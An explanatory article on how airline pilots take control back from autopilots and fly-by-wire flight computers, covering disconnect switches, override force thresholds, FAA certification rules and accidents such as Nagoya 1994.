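# How pilots take control back from automated flight, and how the takeover mechanism is protected from error and attack

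## What taking over from an autopilot involves, and how it can fail

An autopilot is an onboard system that steers an aircraft to targets such as an altitude, a heading and a speed. Airline pilots normally switch it on soon after takeoff and leave it on until the approach. It can malfunction or hold a target that is no longer right, so airliners give pilots several ways to take back control. These rely on switches, wires, software and trained people, all of which can fail. They also create a security problem, because someone could use them to take control of an aircraft and do harm.

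### Three layers of automatic control

Take a two-hour flight from Madrid to Zurich with two pilots in the cockpit. Driscoll, Roy and colleagues, in *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, divide the automation on an airliner into three layers: flight management, autopilot and flight control. (They work at Honeywell, which makes avionics, and at NASA, and their subject is airline flight with one pilot on board and help from the ground.)

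Before departure, the pilots enter their route into the flight management system, the computer that holds the flight plan. It works out the path between points on the route, with a height and speed for each stage, and sends these to the autopilot as targets. The autopilot turns the targets into manoeuvres. To reach 35,000 feet, for example, it raises the nose, then lowers it as the aircraft nears that height. At the lowest level, flight control moves the surfaces on the wings and tail and keeps the aircraft stable, while engine control manages thrust. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers also turn the pilot's own inputs into surface movements, so flight control is still partly automated when the autopilot is off.

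The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates the upper two layers in its guidance *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), now published as *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*. Flight management plans the path and speeds, and the flight guidance system carries out that plan. The FAA uses "flight guidance system" to mean the autopilot, automatic thrust and the steering cues on the pilots' displays.

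People can step in at any layer. If a controller near Zurich asks for a left turn, a pilot can turn the heading knob, and the autopilot leaves the planned route but keeps flying the aircraft. A pilot who moves the control wheel has more authority over the aircraft but also more to do. Driscoll and colleagues find that, for a pilot on the ground, commands that enter near the bottom layer also carry more authority but need a radio link with much less delay.

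A transfer of control to the pilot is called a takeover when the pilot initiates it and a handover when the automation does, for instance because a sensor has failed. A pilot who takes over knows that they are now flying and usually knows why, but after a handover they may need time to find out both.

### Four ways of taking control

A pilot can disengage the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel. The autopilot then stops moving the controls, and the pilot flies by hand. The FAA wants the button within reach of a finger or thumb, easy to find without looking, and usable with the other hand on the thrust levers. A light and a sound follow even when the pilot meant to press it, because somebody has to fly from that moment on. Where a safety assessment shows the need for a second way to disengage, the FAA accepts the engagement switch, the trim switch on the control wheel, or a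 bar on the autopilot's control panel, but not circuit breakers.

Suppose instead that another aircraft appears ahead and the pilot pulls hard on the controls without pressing any button. This is an override, an action against a function that is still engaged. Many autopilots disengage under enough force. On some types the FAA has accepted a threshold of 25 pounds at the column or wheel, with higher forces for some approaches and landings. Other autopilots stay engaged, and the pilot has to hold the controls against them. An autopilot can also adjust the trim, the setting (often of the whole horizontal tail) that holds the aircraft's pitch without force on the controls. If the autopilot trims against the pilot's input during an override, the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disengages. The FAA's guidance is that autopilots should not trim this way.

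A third method is to cut the power. An electric motor drives the trim on many airliners, and a faulty command can keep that motor running after the autopilot is off. A cut-out switch stops the motor by removing its electricity, whatever the software is commanding. The pilot then has to trim by some other means, such as a wheel turned by hand.

Fly-by-wire aircraft need one more method, because computers still relay the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces when the autopilot is off. These computers may resist a command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits of speed, angle or load, a function called envelope protection. If it acts on false data, the pilot needs the flight controls to revert to a simpler mode, in which the surfaces follow the pilot's inputs more directly and some or all of the protections are gone. Some aircraft have a switch for this. On others, the controls revert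 when computers or sensors fail or when the crew turns them off.

### How a takeover goes wrong

The simplest failure is that the mechanism does not release control when the pilot tries to take over, for example because a contact in the button has broken or the motor keeps running. *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires manufacturers to assess the effects of such a failure.

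The mechanism may also disconnect the autopilot when the pilot does not intend it to. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who gently bumps the control column while getting into or out of the seat, which should not disconnect the autopilot. Designers have to compromise on the force threshold, because a lower one helps a pilot who is struggling with the autopilot but also makes it easier to disconnect by accident.

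A takeover mechanism with no electrical fault can still give control to someone who is not ready. Driscoll and colleagues describe degrees of being "out of the loop", which means not having followed the flight closely enough to control it at once. A pilot may be in the lavatory, or in the seat doing paperwork, or alert but unsure what has just happened. Until that pilot catches up, nobody is in control of the aircraft. An earlier warning helps in some cases. For example, if the autopilot is holding the aircraft against a growing trim error, the FAA wants the crew to be warned before a disengagement causes a jolt. Its guidance calls this principle "bark before bite".

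Last, the mechanism may give control to the wrong person. A button works for anyone who presses it, including a hijacker. Even an authorised pilot can be the wrong person. Driscoll and colleagues note that a seizure or dementia can produce actions on the controls that look, at least in part, like those of a suicidal pilot. Letting someone on the ground overrule the cockpit changes who holds ultimate authority, meaning whose command prevails when commands conflict. It does not solve the problem, because an insider, an intruder or a broken component could then use that power against a sound crew.

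### Integrity and availability

Engineers call a stuck button a failure of availability, meaning that the system does not work when called upon, and a spurious disconnection a failure of integrity, meaning that it carries out a wrong command. Measures that improve one property typically harm the other. Driscoll and colleagues show this with a receiver that gets the same message over two independent links. If the two copies differ, a receiver built for availability picks one and carries on, while a receiver built for integrity rejects both.

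The same choice arises with two disconnect switches. As an invented example, suppose that each switch fails to respond to one press in 1,000 and trips by itself on one flight in 1,000, that the faults are independent, and that the pilot uses the switches once per flight. If either switch alone can disengage the autopilot, the pilot is unable to disengage it only when both fail, on one flight in a million. But a false trip of either switch also disengages it, on about one flight in 500. If the design requires both switches to agree, the pilot is unable to disengage the autopilot on about one flight in 500, and false trips disengage it on about one in a million. Three switches with a two-out-of-three vote reduce each kind of failure to about three flights in a million, ignoring faults in the voting circuit. This is why Driscoll and colleagues conclude that a system needs at least three channels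 to protect against both kinds of failure.

Protecting the integrity of commands also doesn't guarantee safety. Rejecting a doubtful command is safe only if doing nothing is safe, which with an autopilot depends on the situation. An autopilot that stays on may be flying the aircraft into danger, while one that disconnects leaves nobody flying until a pilot takes the controls.

### How rare a failure has to be

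Regulators classify a failure by its worst effects, then limit how often it may occur. The scale below comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which uses terms harmonised with the European regulator's. Each figure is an approximate upper limit on the average probability of failure per flight hour. The last column gives the assurance level that normally goes with each class in the industry's standards for airborne software and electronic hardware.

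| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too burdened to rely on; a few people seriously or fatally injured | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra workload; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
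| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the British regulator's work on the standard for Concorde in the 1960s. The regulator took severe accidents to occur about once in a million flight hours and estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which left one in ten million for all system failures together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, giving each one in a billion. The FAA still uses the figure, on the grounds that service experience has borne it out, but does not treat meeting it as sufficient. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable, and a manufacturer cannot rely on a calculation if experience shows that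 the failure can happen.

Assurance levels exist because the probability of design mistakes can't be calculated this way. Wires break at some average rate, but a software error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure only under certain conditions. Testers cannot try every state of a complex system, so the FAA looks at how the developers checked that the requirements were complete and correct, and how they verified the design against them. This work must be more rigorous the worse the possible effect of a fault, from level E, where it would not affect safety, to level A, where it could destroy the aircraft. A level therefore grades the evidence about development rather than giving a measured failure rate.

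Takeover mechanisms are also idle most of the time, so a fault in one can go unnoticed. If the wire to a disconnect button breaks during cruise, the button looks normal until the pilot presses it on approach. The FAA calls a failure that nobody detects when it occurs a latent failure. Until *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the FAA's rules, the agency could certify an aircraft in which a latent failure plus one more could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers now have to eliminate such combinations where practical and limit the rest. One accepted way is to keep the latent failure's rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup switch that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check every 100 hours. If the chance that the switch has already failed is 1 in 1,000, the autopilot malfunction that would make it necessary may occur no more than once in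 a million hours, which limits the combined probability to one in a billion per hour. An ordinary landing tests the main button but not a backup that pilots never use.

This calculation assigns no probability to crew error, because the FAA considers doing so unfeasible at present. Manufacturers must instead verify that the crew will recognise the failure and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. If so, the analysis may count the action as done. This is defensible, since any estimate would be poor, but it means that even the takeover most likely to fail through human error can be counted as a success. The result therefore depends on whether the judgement about the crew was right.

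### Why an attacker does not fit the scale

Two failures with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each have a joint probability of 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, but the FAA does not assume that they are. A shared power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems or an error in a specification can disable systems that appear separate, including "any system and an associated safeguard", a description that fits an autopilot and its disconnect button. If a manufacturer cannot show that the failures are independent, the FAA treats them together as a single failure.

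The FAA's analysis covers external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts", and separate industry standards deal with security. The exclusion makes sense mathematically. An attacker who has corrupted the autopilot and can also reach the disconnect circuit will disable both, so the second failure is close to certain once the first has happened, and multiplying their random failure rates gives a meaninglessly small number. An attacker who wants a crash can also wait for the last minute before landing, when a random fault would occur only by chance. There is no stable rate of attack per flight hour to use instead, because attackers change their methods when they learn what the defences are.

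It is less clear how much the engineering against random faults helps against deliberate attacks. Driscoll and colleagues call these two dangers "Murphy and Satan", and argue that they converge at very low probabilities. Once a designer has to consider failures rarer than about one in ten million per hour, roughly the rate at which a single chip fails, the faults include behaviour as perverse as anything an enemy could devise, and protection against wrong commands has to cope with both. They make an exception for coordination, because a person can strike several parts at once, while independent parts fail separately. But they add that a design can lose this advantage if one box connects to many of the aircraft's controls so that someone on the ground can operate them. A fault in that box can then look just like a coordinated attack.

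## Disconnect switches and pilot force, from the first autopilots to the current rule

A pilot could override an early autopilot by pushing the controls harder than it did. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in France in 1914, and later designs worked similarly for decades. Gyroscopes sensed a change in the aircraft's attitude, and an actuator called a servo moved the controls to correct it. The servo had limited force, or drove the controls through a clutch that slipped under a heavy load, so a pilot could overpower it if it moved the controls the wrong way. US rules for small aeroplanes long accepted an autopilot that the pilot could overpower as an alternative to one that could be disconnected quickly.

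A clutch protects the pilot only if it slips at the right load. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* (1999), a proposed policy for certifying autopilots, still asked manufacturers to guard against clutches that a mechanic could set to a dangerous value.

Even with a clutch, a pilot can overpower only the servo that moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal tail. A separate motor moves the trim, and the pilot's push does not affect it. If the autopilot runs that motor against the pilot, the tail stays out of position after the autopilot disengages.

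### What the older rule assumed

Until 2006, the US rule for airliners required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", with a release on each control wheel. It also required that a malfunction not cause a hazardous deviation if the pilot began to correct it within a reasonable time, which certification tests took to be a few seconds at most. The old text appears in the FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System* (1997), the file of a working group of regulators and manufacturers that the agency set up to revise the rule. Unlike the European rule, the US rule did not require a warning when the autopilot disengaged. It also did not specify what should happen when a pilot pushes against an engaged autopilot.

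The FAA explained its reasoning in its 1999 notice. It had certified autopilots as conveniences that reduced the crew's workload but left the crew responsible for the flight path. In guidance from 1968, it had said that at least one pilot should monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times. The FAA therefore expected the crew to know when the autopilot was not flying safely, whether through their training and procedures, a dedicated warning, or a change in the aircraft's attitude or engine noise.

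By 1999 the agency no longer trusted pilots to notice such changes reliably. An autopilot failure can roll an aircraft so slowly that nobody feels it. In a 1991 incident, a crew cruising at 31,000 feet checked their instruments after navigation failure lights came on, and found the aircraft in a steep bank. It lost about 10,000 feet and came close to supersonic speed before they recovered. The autopilot can also hide the effects of ice, because it compensates as ice builds up on the wings and the controls become less effective. When it reaches the limit of its authority, it disengages, and the pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall.

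### Two disconnections that the crews missed

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 broke off their approach to Miami because a light for the nose wheel had not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot of their Lockheed L-1011 to hold that altitude, and turned their attention to the light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought somebody had probably pressed on a control column accidentally, perhaps the captain as he turned to speak to the flight engineer. A force of 15 to 20 pounds was enough to switch off the altitude hold. The autopilot stayed engaged but no longer held the altitude, and the aircraft began to descend gently. A single chime sounded when it had dropped 250 feet, but nobody reacted. The aircraft flew into the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

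The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes. That was correct under the 1968 guidance, since it meant one of them should have been watching. But they had engaged the autopilot partly to free themselves to deal with something else.

On 23 March 1994, the captain of Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, let his teenage son sit in his seat. While the autopilot was engaged, the boy turned the control wheel and held it with enough force to disconnect the autopilot from the ailerons, the surfaces that bank the aircraft. The rest of the autopilot stayed on. The bank was already steep when the pilots recognised the problem. They lost control while trying to recover, and all 75 people on board died. The Russian investigators blamed the captain for letting his son touch the controls. They also found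 that the A310 gave no warning of the partial disconnection and that the pilots may not have known it was possible.

In both cases, force on the controls switched off part of the autopilot, though no one intended to take over. The crews kept acting as if the autopilot were still fully engaged.

### Nagoya, 1994

Five weeks after the Aeroflot crash, the crew of a closely related Airbus had the opposite problem. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600R from Taipei with 271 people on board, was approaching Nagoya in good weather with the first officer flying by hand. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

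The first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around (the climb away from an abandoned landing). This lever sits below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots move it with their fingers in the same direction as they would to reduce thrust. The commission thought he might have mistaken it for the button that disconnects the automatic thrust, or caught it while adjusting thrust. The aircraft hit the ground 100 seconds after he triggered the lever. In the table, a more negative tail angle pushes the nose up more strongly.

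| Seconds after go lever | Altitude in feet | Tail angle | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070 | −5.3° | First officer triggers the lever and thrust increases |
| 13 | 1,040 | −5.3° | One of the pilots engages both autopilots |
| 32 | 880 | −12.3° | Tail is close to its nose-up limit |
| 44 | 700 | −12.3° | First officer disengages both autopilots |
| 52 | 570 | −12.3° | An automatic protection against stalling adds thrust |
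| 58 | 510 | −12.3° | Captain takes the controls |
| 66 | 600 | −12.3° | Captain adds thrust for a go-around |
| 86 | 1,730 | −7.4° | Aircraft has stalled and starts to fall |

Nobody on the voice recording mentions engaging the autopilots, and the commission could not establish which pilot did it. The pilots may have wanted help getting back down to the approach path. But the steering cues on their displays were already in go-around mode, and the autopilots engaged in the same mode. The captain saw this and told the first officer to disengage it. The commission believes that the crew used only the landing mode button, which could not cancel a go-around unless they first selected another mode for direction and another for climb or descent.

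The first officer was therefore pushing to descend while the autopilots were commanding a climb. He overpowered them at the elevators, which were 3.5° nose-down when the autopilots engaged. The autopilots then trimmed the tail nose-up for about 18 seconds. He pushed further to compensate, reaching 8.5° of elevator, and the aircraft descended for a while. But the tail has about three times the area of the elevators and a much larger effect per degree of movement, so the nose-up trim was overcoming his push. He also tried the trim switch on his control wheel, probably to relieve the load on his arms. The recorder picked up three attempts, but the A300 blocked this switch while the autopilots were engaged in that mode. The captain kept telling him to push.

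The autopilots disengaged as intended when the first officer finally disconnected them, but the tail stayed at −12.3°. He told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. The aircraft slowed until its stall protection added thrust, which raised the nose further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward. He first tried to continue the landing, then decided to go around and added more thrust. The nose rose to 52° above the horizon, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

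The commission found that the computers controlling the tail had worked as designed. The disconnect button also worked, so a better one would not have helped. Pressing it earlier would have helped, because every second the first officer spent pushing against the engaged autopilots made the aircraft harder to take over.

#### Why the crew pushed

The commission gives three possible reasons why the captain kept ordering the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, he may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled the go-around mode, or he may have believed, perhaps from his experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could safely override the autopilots. The A300's design also supported this belief to some extent, because pilots could help the autopilot by hand while it was joining the approach path.

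The operating manual warned against overriding the autopilot in landing and go-around modes, but the commission found the manual hard to understand. The first officer's training record had a tick beside an item on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but nobody could establish what his instructor had shown him. People involved from France and Taiwan said that a simulator in Thailand, where both pilots had trained, did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

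Little in the cockpit could correct a wrong belief. In a letter to the FAA four months after the accident, the NTSB (1994) noted that the A300 made a distinctive sound when a pilot trimmed the tail with the switches, but none when the autopilot did. The trim wheel turned almost silently, and no light showed that the aircraft was out of trim. Boeing and Douglas airliners had several protections against this situation, which worked at every altitude and in every mode. Depending on the type, the autopilot disconnected when a pilot pushed on the column or used the trim switch, and moving the column against the trim could cut power to the trim motor.

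#### A modification that came too late

Pilots could also disconnect the A300's autopilot by applying about 33 pounds of force to the control column in most modes, but not in go-around mode or the last part of a landing. Airbus had introduced this function after an A300 went badly out of trim in 1985. Two more incidents followed, at Helsinki in 1989 and at Moscow in 1991, both after the autopilot had switched to go-around mode. At Moscow, an A310 pitched up steeply three times. According to the NTSB, the first climb took the aircraft high enough for the crew's force to disconnect the autopilot, but the crew did not know the position of the horizontal stabilizer and went through two more climbs before regaining control.

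In June 1993, Airbus offered airlines a modification that let the same force disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when a flight control computer was next sent for repair. No computer was sent in the ten months before the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and prevented the out-of-trim condition. This is convincing because the aircraft was above 400 feet the whole time the autopilots were engaged. The commission criticised Airbus for taking years to respond to the incidents and for explaining them poorly to airlines. It also thought the French authorities should have made the modification compulsory.

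The NTSB thought the modification did not go far enough. Below 400 feet, a pilot could still push against an engaged autopilot while it trimmed the other way, with enough time before landing for the tail to reach its limit. The NTSB asked the FAA to require autopilots to disconnect under a specified input at any altitude and in any mode. It also asked for an alert whenever the tail was moving, and for better training.

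### The argument over earlier warnings

The FAA began studying cockpit automation in 1994, set up its working group in 1997, and used the 1999 notice as interim guidance while the group worked. The main addition was a warning before the autopilot disconnected. The FAA listed conditions that might justify the warning, including an aircraft out of trim, an autopilot near the limit of its authority, a low speed, and an unusual bank or pitch angle. It also cautioned that automatic disconnection was not always the safest response, especially if the trim could cause a large upset.

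Manufacturers and others objected to parts of this, and the FAA answered them in the final version, also called *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*. One commenter said that crews would rely on the alerts and monitor the autopilot less. The FAA replied that other cockpit alerts had improved safety and that pilots sometimes missed even obvious signs of trouble. It offered no evidence on whether pilots monitored less when they had alerts.

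A more technical objection was that a warning before disconnection would keep a failed autopilot engaged for longer, when many failures called for it to disconnect at once. The FAA agreed that if nothing reveals a failure in advance, the autopilot should still disconnect immediately, without an earlier warning. Commenters also feared frequent false alarms, because some of the listed conditions occur in normal flight. The agency agreed that designers would have to choose the thresholds carefully.

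### The rule of 2006

The working group reported in 2002, and the FAA adopted a new version of the rule in April 2006. No later amendment appears in the eCFR text from June 2026. The rule covers the autopilot, automatic thrust, and the steering cues on the pilots' displays.

The group named eleven accidents and incidents that its proposals might have prevented or made less severe, including Nagoya and the 1991 incident at Moscow. It called this assessment very subjective, since each event had many causes. It noted that the new requirements would not affect aircraft already certified, so older types could keep their designs unless a regulator ordered a change.

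#### The button and its backup

Paragraph (a) requires a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel or its equivalent. It also requires one for the automatic thrust on the thrust levers, so that pilots do not have to move their hands in a busy moment. Under the FAA's guidance, pilots should be able to press the autopilot button without changing their grip or accidentally moving the wheel, and nearby radio and trim switches should not get in the way. Designers should also consider whether pilots can reach the button when the wheel is far from its normal position or under heavy force, as it was at Nagoya, and whether they may need to use the other hand.

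Paragraph (b) covers failure of the disconnect button. The 1999 policy had proposed a second means of disengagement unless the probability of the button failing met the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. The FAA's working group considered fixed probabilities but decided that aircraft differed too much, so the final rule requires a safety assessment instead. Under paragraph 89 of the guidance, manufacturers should assess what happens if the button fails during an approach, and whether the crew could feasibly disengage the autopilot another way at that point. If a manufacturer concludes that a pilot could land by hand with the autopilot still engaged, it should demonstrate this in flight.

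If a second method is needed, the manufacturer should consider whether it is independent of the first, whether each pilot can reach it easily, and whether it could fail unnoticed. The FAA does not say why it rejects circuit breakers as a second method. One likely reason is that breakers tend to sit in rows of similar parts away from the pilots' hands, so a pilot struggling with the controls would have trouble finding the right one. A breaker may also cut power to equipment the pilot still needs.

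#### The disturbance and the warning

Paragraphs (c) to (e) limit the disturbance when an automatic function engages or disengages. In normal conditions, the disturbance may cause no more than a slight increase in workload or some physical discomfort. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be larger and may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. A design that left pilots with an aircraft like the one at Nagoya after disengagement would have difficulty meeting this limit.

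Paragraph (j) requires the light and sound that follow a disengagement to be distinct from all other cockpit warnings. The FAA wants the sound to last long enough for the crew to hear and recognise it, but not so long that they cannot talk to each other. It should continue until a pilot silences it by pressing the disengagement button again, re-engaging the autopilot or using another acceptable method.

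This warning would not necessarily have sounded on Eastern 401, because only the altitude hold had switched off. Paragraph (i) covers such cases by requiring the cockpit to show the current mode and any changes to it. The FAA acknowledges that busy crews miss these displays and asks designers to add an alert where missing a change would be dangerous. It also asks for separate pitch and roll indications if the autopilot can engage separately in each. Such an indication might have shown the Aeroflot crew that nothing was controlling the bank, if they had looked at it.

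Paragraph 45 of the guidance covers the FAA's "bark before bite" alerts, which come before a large disturbance. If ice forms on one wing, or one engine produces less thrust than the other, the autopilot can hold the wings level by keeping the control wheel turned to one side. If it then disengages, the aircraft starts to roll with nobody holding the wheel. The FAA suggests an alert while the autopilot is still holding that correction, so that a pilot can take hold of the controls and disengage it deliberately. The FAA also prefers the autopilot to stay engaged when the aircraft is out of trim.

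Some design features involved in the Nagoya accident remain acceptable. An autopilot should still engage in the mode shown by the steering cues where possible, although designers must consider whether this could confuse the crew. Designers may still block the pilot's trim switch while the autopilot is engaged. This prevents a jolt, but at Nagoya it removed one way to stop the tail from moving. The FAA mentions that pilots who change aircraft types have confused the go-around control with the button that disconnects automatic thrust. Such a mix-up is one of the commission's explanations for how the accident began.

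### How hard a pilot should have to push

Under paragraph (l), the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. The FAA's working group decided against prohibiting overrides, even though several had ended in injuries or deaths, because force might be a crew's last means of regaining control after a failure. A prohibition would probably not have worked anyway, because a startled pilot pulls on the controls before thinking of the disconnect button.

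Paragraph 30 of the FAA's guidance sets conditions for autopilots that disengage under force and for those that do not. If force disengages the autopilot, the disengagement must cause no more than a minor disturbance in normal conditions. The autopilot also should not trim against the pilot during a long push that is too light to disengage it. If the autopilot stays engaged under force, the manufacturer must show that a long push is not hazardous, even if the pilot suddenly lets go. The guidance also covers pilots who press lightly on the controls to "assist" the autopilot, which is what the Nagoya crew may have thought they were doing.

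This gives manufacturers more freedom than the NTSB wanted in 1994, when it asked for autopilots to disconnect in every mode when the pilot applies force to the controls. The working group acknowledged that its solutions might differ from the NTSB's recommendations but believed that they met the intent of those recommendations. The solutions do meet that intent on trim, because a pilot who pushes against an engaged autopilot should no longer end up with the tail trimmed to its limit.

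Choosing how much force should disconnect the autopilot is a harder problem. With a threshold of 15 pounds, someone turning round in the seat can disconnect it by accident. A hypothetical threshold of 50 pounds would make accidental disconnections rarer, but a pilot might push with 40 pounds of force for half a minute and believe that the autopilot was off. A clear warning makes an accidental disconnection less dangerous, since a crew that knows the autopilot has disengaged can fly by hand or switch it back on. It doesn't help the pilot pushing with 40 pounds of force, because it sounds only when the autopilot disengages.

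An accidental disconnection in cruise usually leaves time to recover, but one just before an automatic landing in fog may not. The FAA accepts higher force thresholds for some approaches and landings, which makes accidental disconnection less likely then. But a pilot who disagrees with the autopilot during those phases also has the least time to work out why the controls feel heavy. No single threshold suits both accidental and deliberate pushes on the controls, which is a good reason to stop the trim from opposing the pilot whatever the threshold is.

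Disconnecting an autopilot by force can cause trouble, because the same 30-pound pull that a pilot applies against an engaged autopilot may move the elevators much further once it disengages. In 1999, after upsets on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, the NTSB recommended changing that aircraft's autopilot so that manual inputs would not cause upsets. It also asked the FAA to review all other airliner autopilots for the same problem. The current guidance therefore treats the force needed to disconnect the autopilot separately from the force needed to move the elevators against it. It adds that the figures for a control column may not apply to a sidestick, the small hand controller on many fly-by-wire aircraft.

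## Fly-by-wire: taking over through the computers, 1988 to 2026

At Nagoya, the disconnect button released the controls from the autopilot but left the tail badly out of trim. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, pressing the button still leaves the flight control computers between the pilot and the control surfaces. If those computers fail or use false data, they can pitch the aircraft up or down while the pilot is flying by hand.

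Airbus brought this arrangement into airline service with the A320. It was certified in 1988 and was the first civil aircraft with a full-authority electrical flight control system, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

### Airbus's control laws

A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn a pilot's input into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus pilots fly with a sidestick. In normal law, pulling it back commands a load factor rather than an elevator position. The load factor is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight (1 g in level flight, and more when the aircraft pulls up). If the pilot lets go, the computers hold the flight path and adjust the trim. Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate.

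Normal law also sets limits that a pilot cannot exceed. With the flaps retracted, an A320's computers keep the load between −1 g and 2.5 g, the bank within 67°, and the nose no more than 30° above or 15° below the horizon. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls if this angle is too large. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back at low speed gets the largest angle that the computers allow.

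When enough sensors or computers fail, the controls revert to a simpler law.

| Law | Pulling the sidestick back | Trim | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor | Automatic | Limits on load, pitch, bank, angle of attack and speed |
| Alternate | Commands a load factor | Usually automatic | Load limit remains; most others disappear or become forces that the pilot can overcome |
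| Direct | Moves the elevators in proportion | By hand | None, only warnings |

On the A320, the trim wheel and rudder pedals also work without the flight control computers, so that pilots can keep the aircraft roughly level while they restart the computers.

Pilots can force a reversion by switching off computers, or the units that supply them with air data. The crew of a Lufthansa A321 did this on 5 November 2014, after two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar angles during the climb from Bilbao. The computers used the two readings that agreed, and the stall protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. It lost about 4,000 feet, and the captain had to hold the stick back to stop the descent. Because the aircraft was still high enough, the crew had time to find out which air data unit to switch off. Doing so put the controls into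 alternate law and restored normal handling.

Reversion can also cause trouble, because it removes protections just when the crew is dealing with a failure. Air France 447 was in alternate law when its crew stalled it over the Atlantic in 2009.

### The sidestick priority button

The A320's two sidesticks have no mechanical link, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. If both move their sticks, the computers add the two inputs together, up to the equivalent of one stick's full movement. If one pilot pulls halfway back while the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs cancel out. Airbus later added a voice warning that sounds when both pilots move their sticks at the same time.

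A pilot takes sole control by holding down a red button on their stick. The first press disconnects the autopilot if it is engaged, and holding the button disables the other stick. A voice announces which side has priority, and a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost it. If the pilot holds the button for 40 seconds, the other stick stays off after they release the button, which helps if a colleague has collapsed onto that stick. Pressing the button on either stick reactivates the disabled stick. If both pilots press their buttons, the last to press has priority.

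This works well against a mistake or a medical emergency. It can't settle a deliberate struggle between the pilots, because each can keep taking priority back. Linked control columns are no better in that case, because the stronger pilot would probably win.

The sidestick also makes it much harder for a pilot to keep pushing against the autopilot, as happened at Nagoya. It locks in neutral while the autopilot is engaged, and pushing hard enough to free it disconnects the autopilot.

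### How firm the limits should be

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with conventional columns and wheels. They move together, and they also move when the autopilot is flying, so both pilots can see and feel its commands. The 777 has envelope protection too, but pilots can override it with enough force. Past about 35° of bank, the wheel pushes back, but a pilot can bank further by turning against that force. Near a stall or above the maximum speed, the computers stop trimming in the direction that would make things worse, so the pilot has to hold an increasing force to keep going that way. Unlike Airbus crews, 777 crews have a single guarded switch, on the overhead panel, that disconnects the primary flight computers and leaves a more direct connection between the controls and the surfaces.

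Boeing's reason is that the pilot has final authority over the aircraft. Designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should be able to use the aircraft's full capability, even if that damages it. Airbus's reason is that automation should keep the aircraft within safe limits while letting the pilot use the full range inside them. On an Airbus, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without judging how much is too much. Without that protection, the pilot might pull too gently for fear of stalling, or pull too hard and stall.

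The firm limits keep pilots from using some of the aircraft's performance. An airliner's structure has to carry its highest expected load without lasting damage, and 1.5 times that load for three seconds without breaking. If the highest expected load is 2.5 g, the structure should survive 3.75 g, but an Airbus pilot in normal law cannot exceed 2.5 g. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled about 5 g while recovering from a dive over the Pacific. The aircraft lost parts of its tail but landed safely.

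At low speeds, the wing stalls before it reaches the load limit. The load a wing can produce before stalling grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft can reach 2.5 g only at about 1.6 times its level-flight stall speed or more. On approach, at perhaps 1.3 times the stall speed, the wing would stall at 1.7 g. A pilot who needs as much lift as possible at that speed has to fly close to the stall without going past it, which a computer with good data can do more precisely than a startled person. After US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB found that the protection let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. It also found that the software weakened the effect of his nose-up inputs just before the aircraft hit the water.

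Boeing's approach has a clear advantage in principle when the flight computers receive false data, because a pilot can overpower a protection that acts wrongly. But Boeing later fitted the 737 MAX with MCAS, a function that could repeatedly trim the nose down on false data from one sensor.

### How the computers check each other

An A330, whose design follows the A320's in many respects, has three primary flight control computers and two simpler secondary ones. According to the ATSB, one primary computer acts as the master. It calculates where each control surface should be and sends orders to the computers that move the surfaces, including the secondary ones. If the master fails, another primary computer replaces it. Four of the five computers can move the elevators, in a fixed order of priority.

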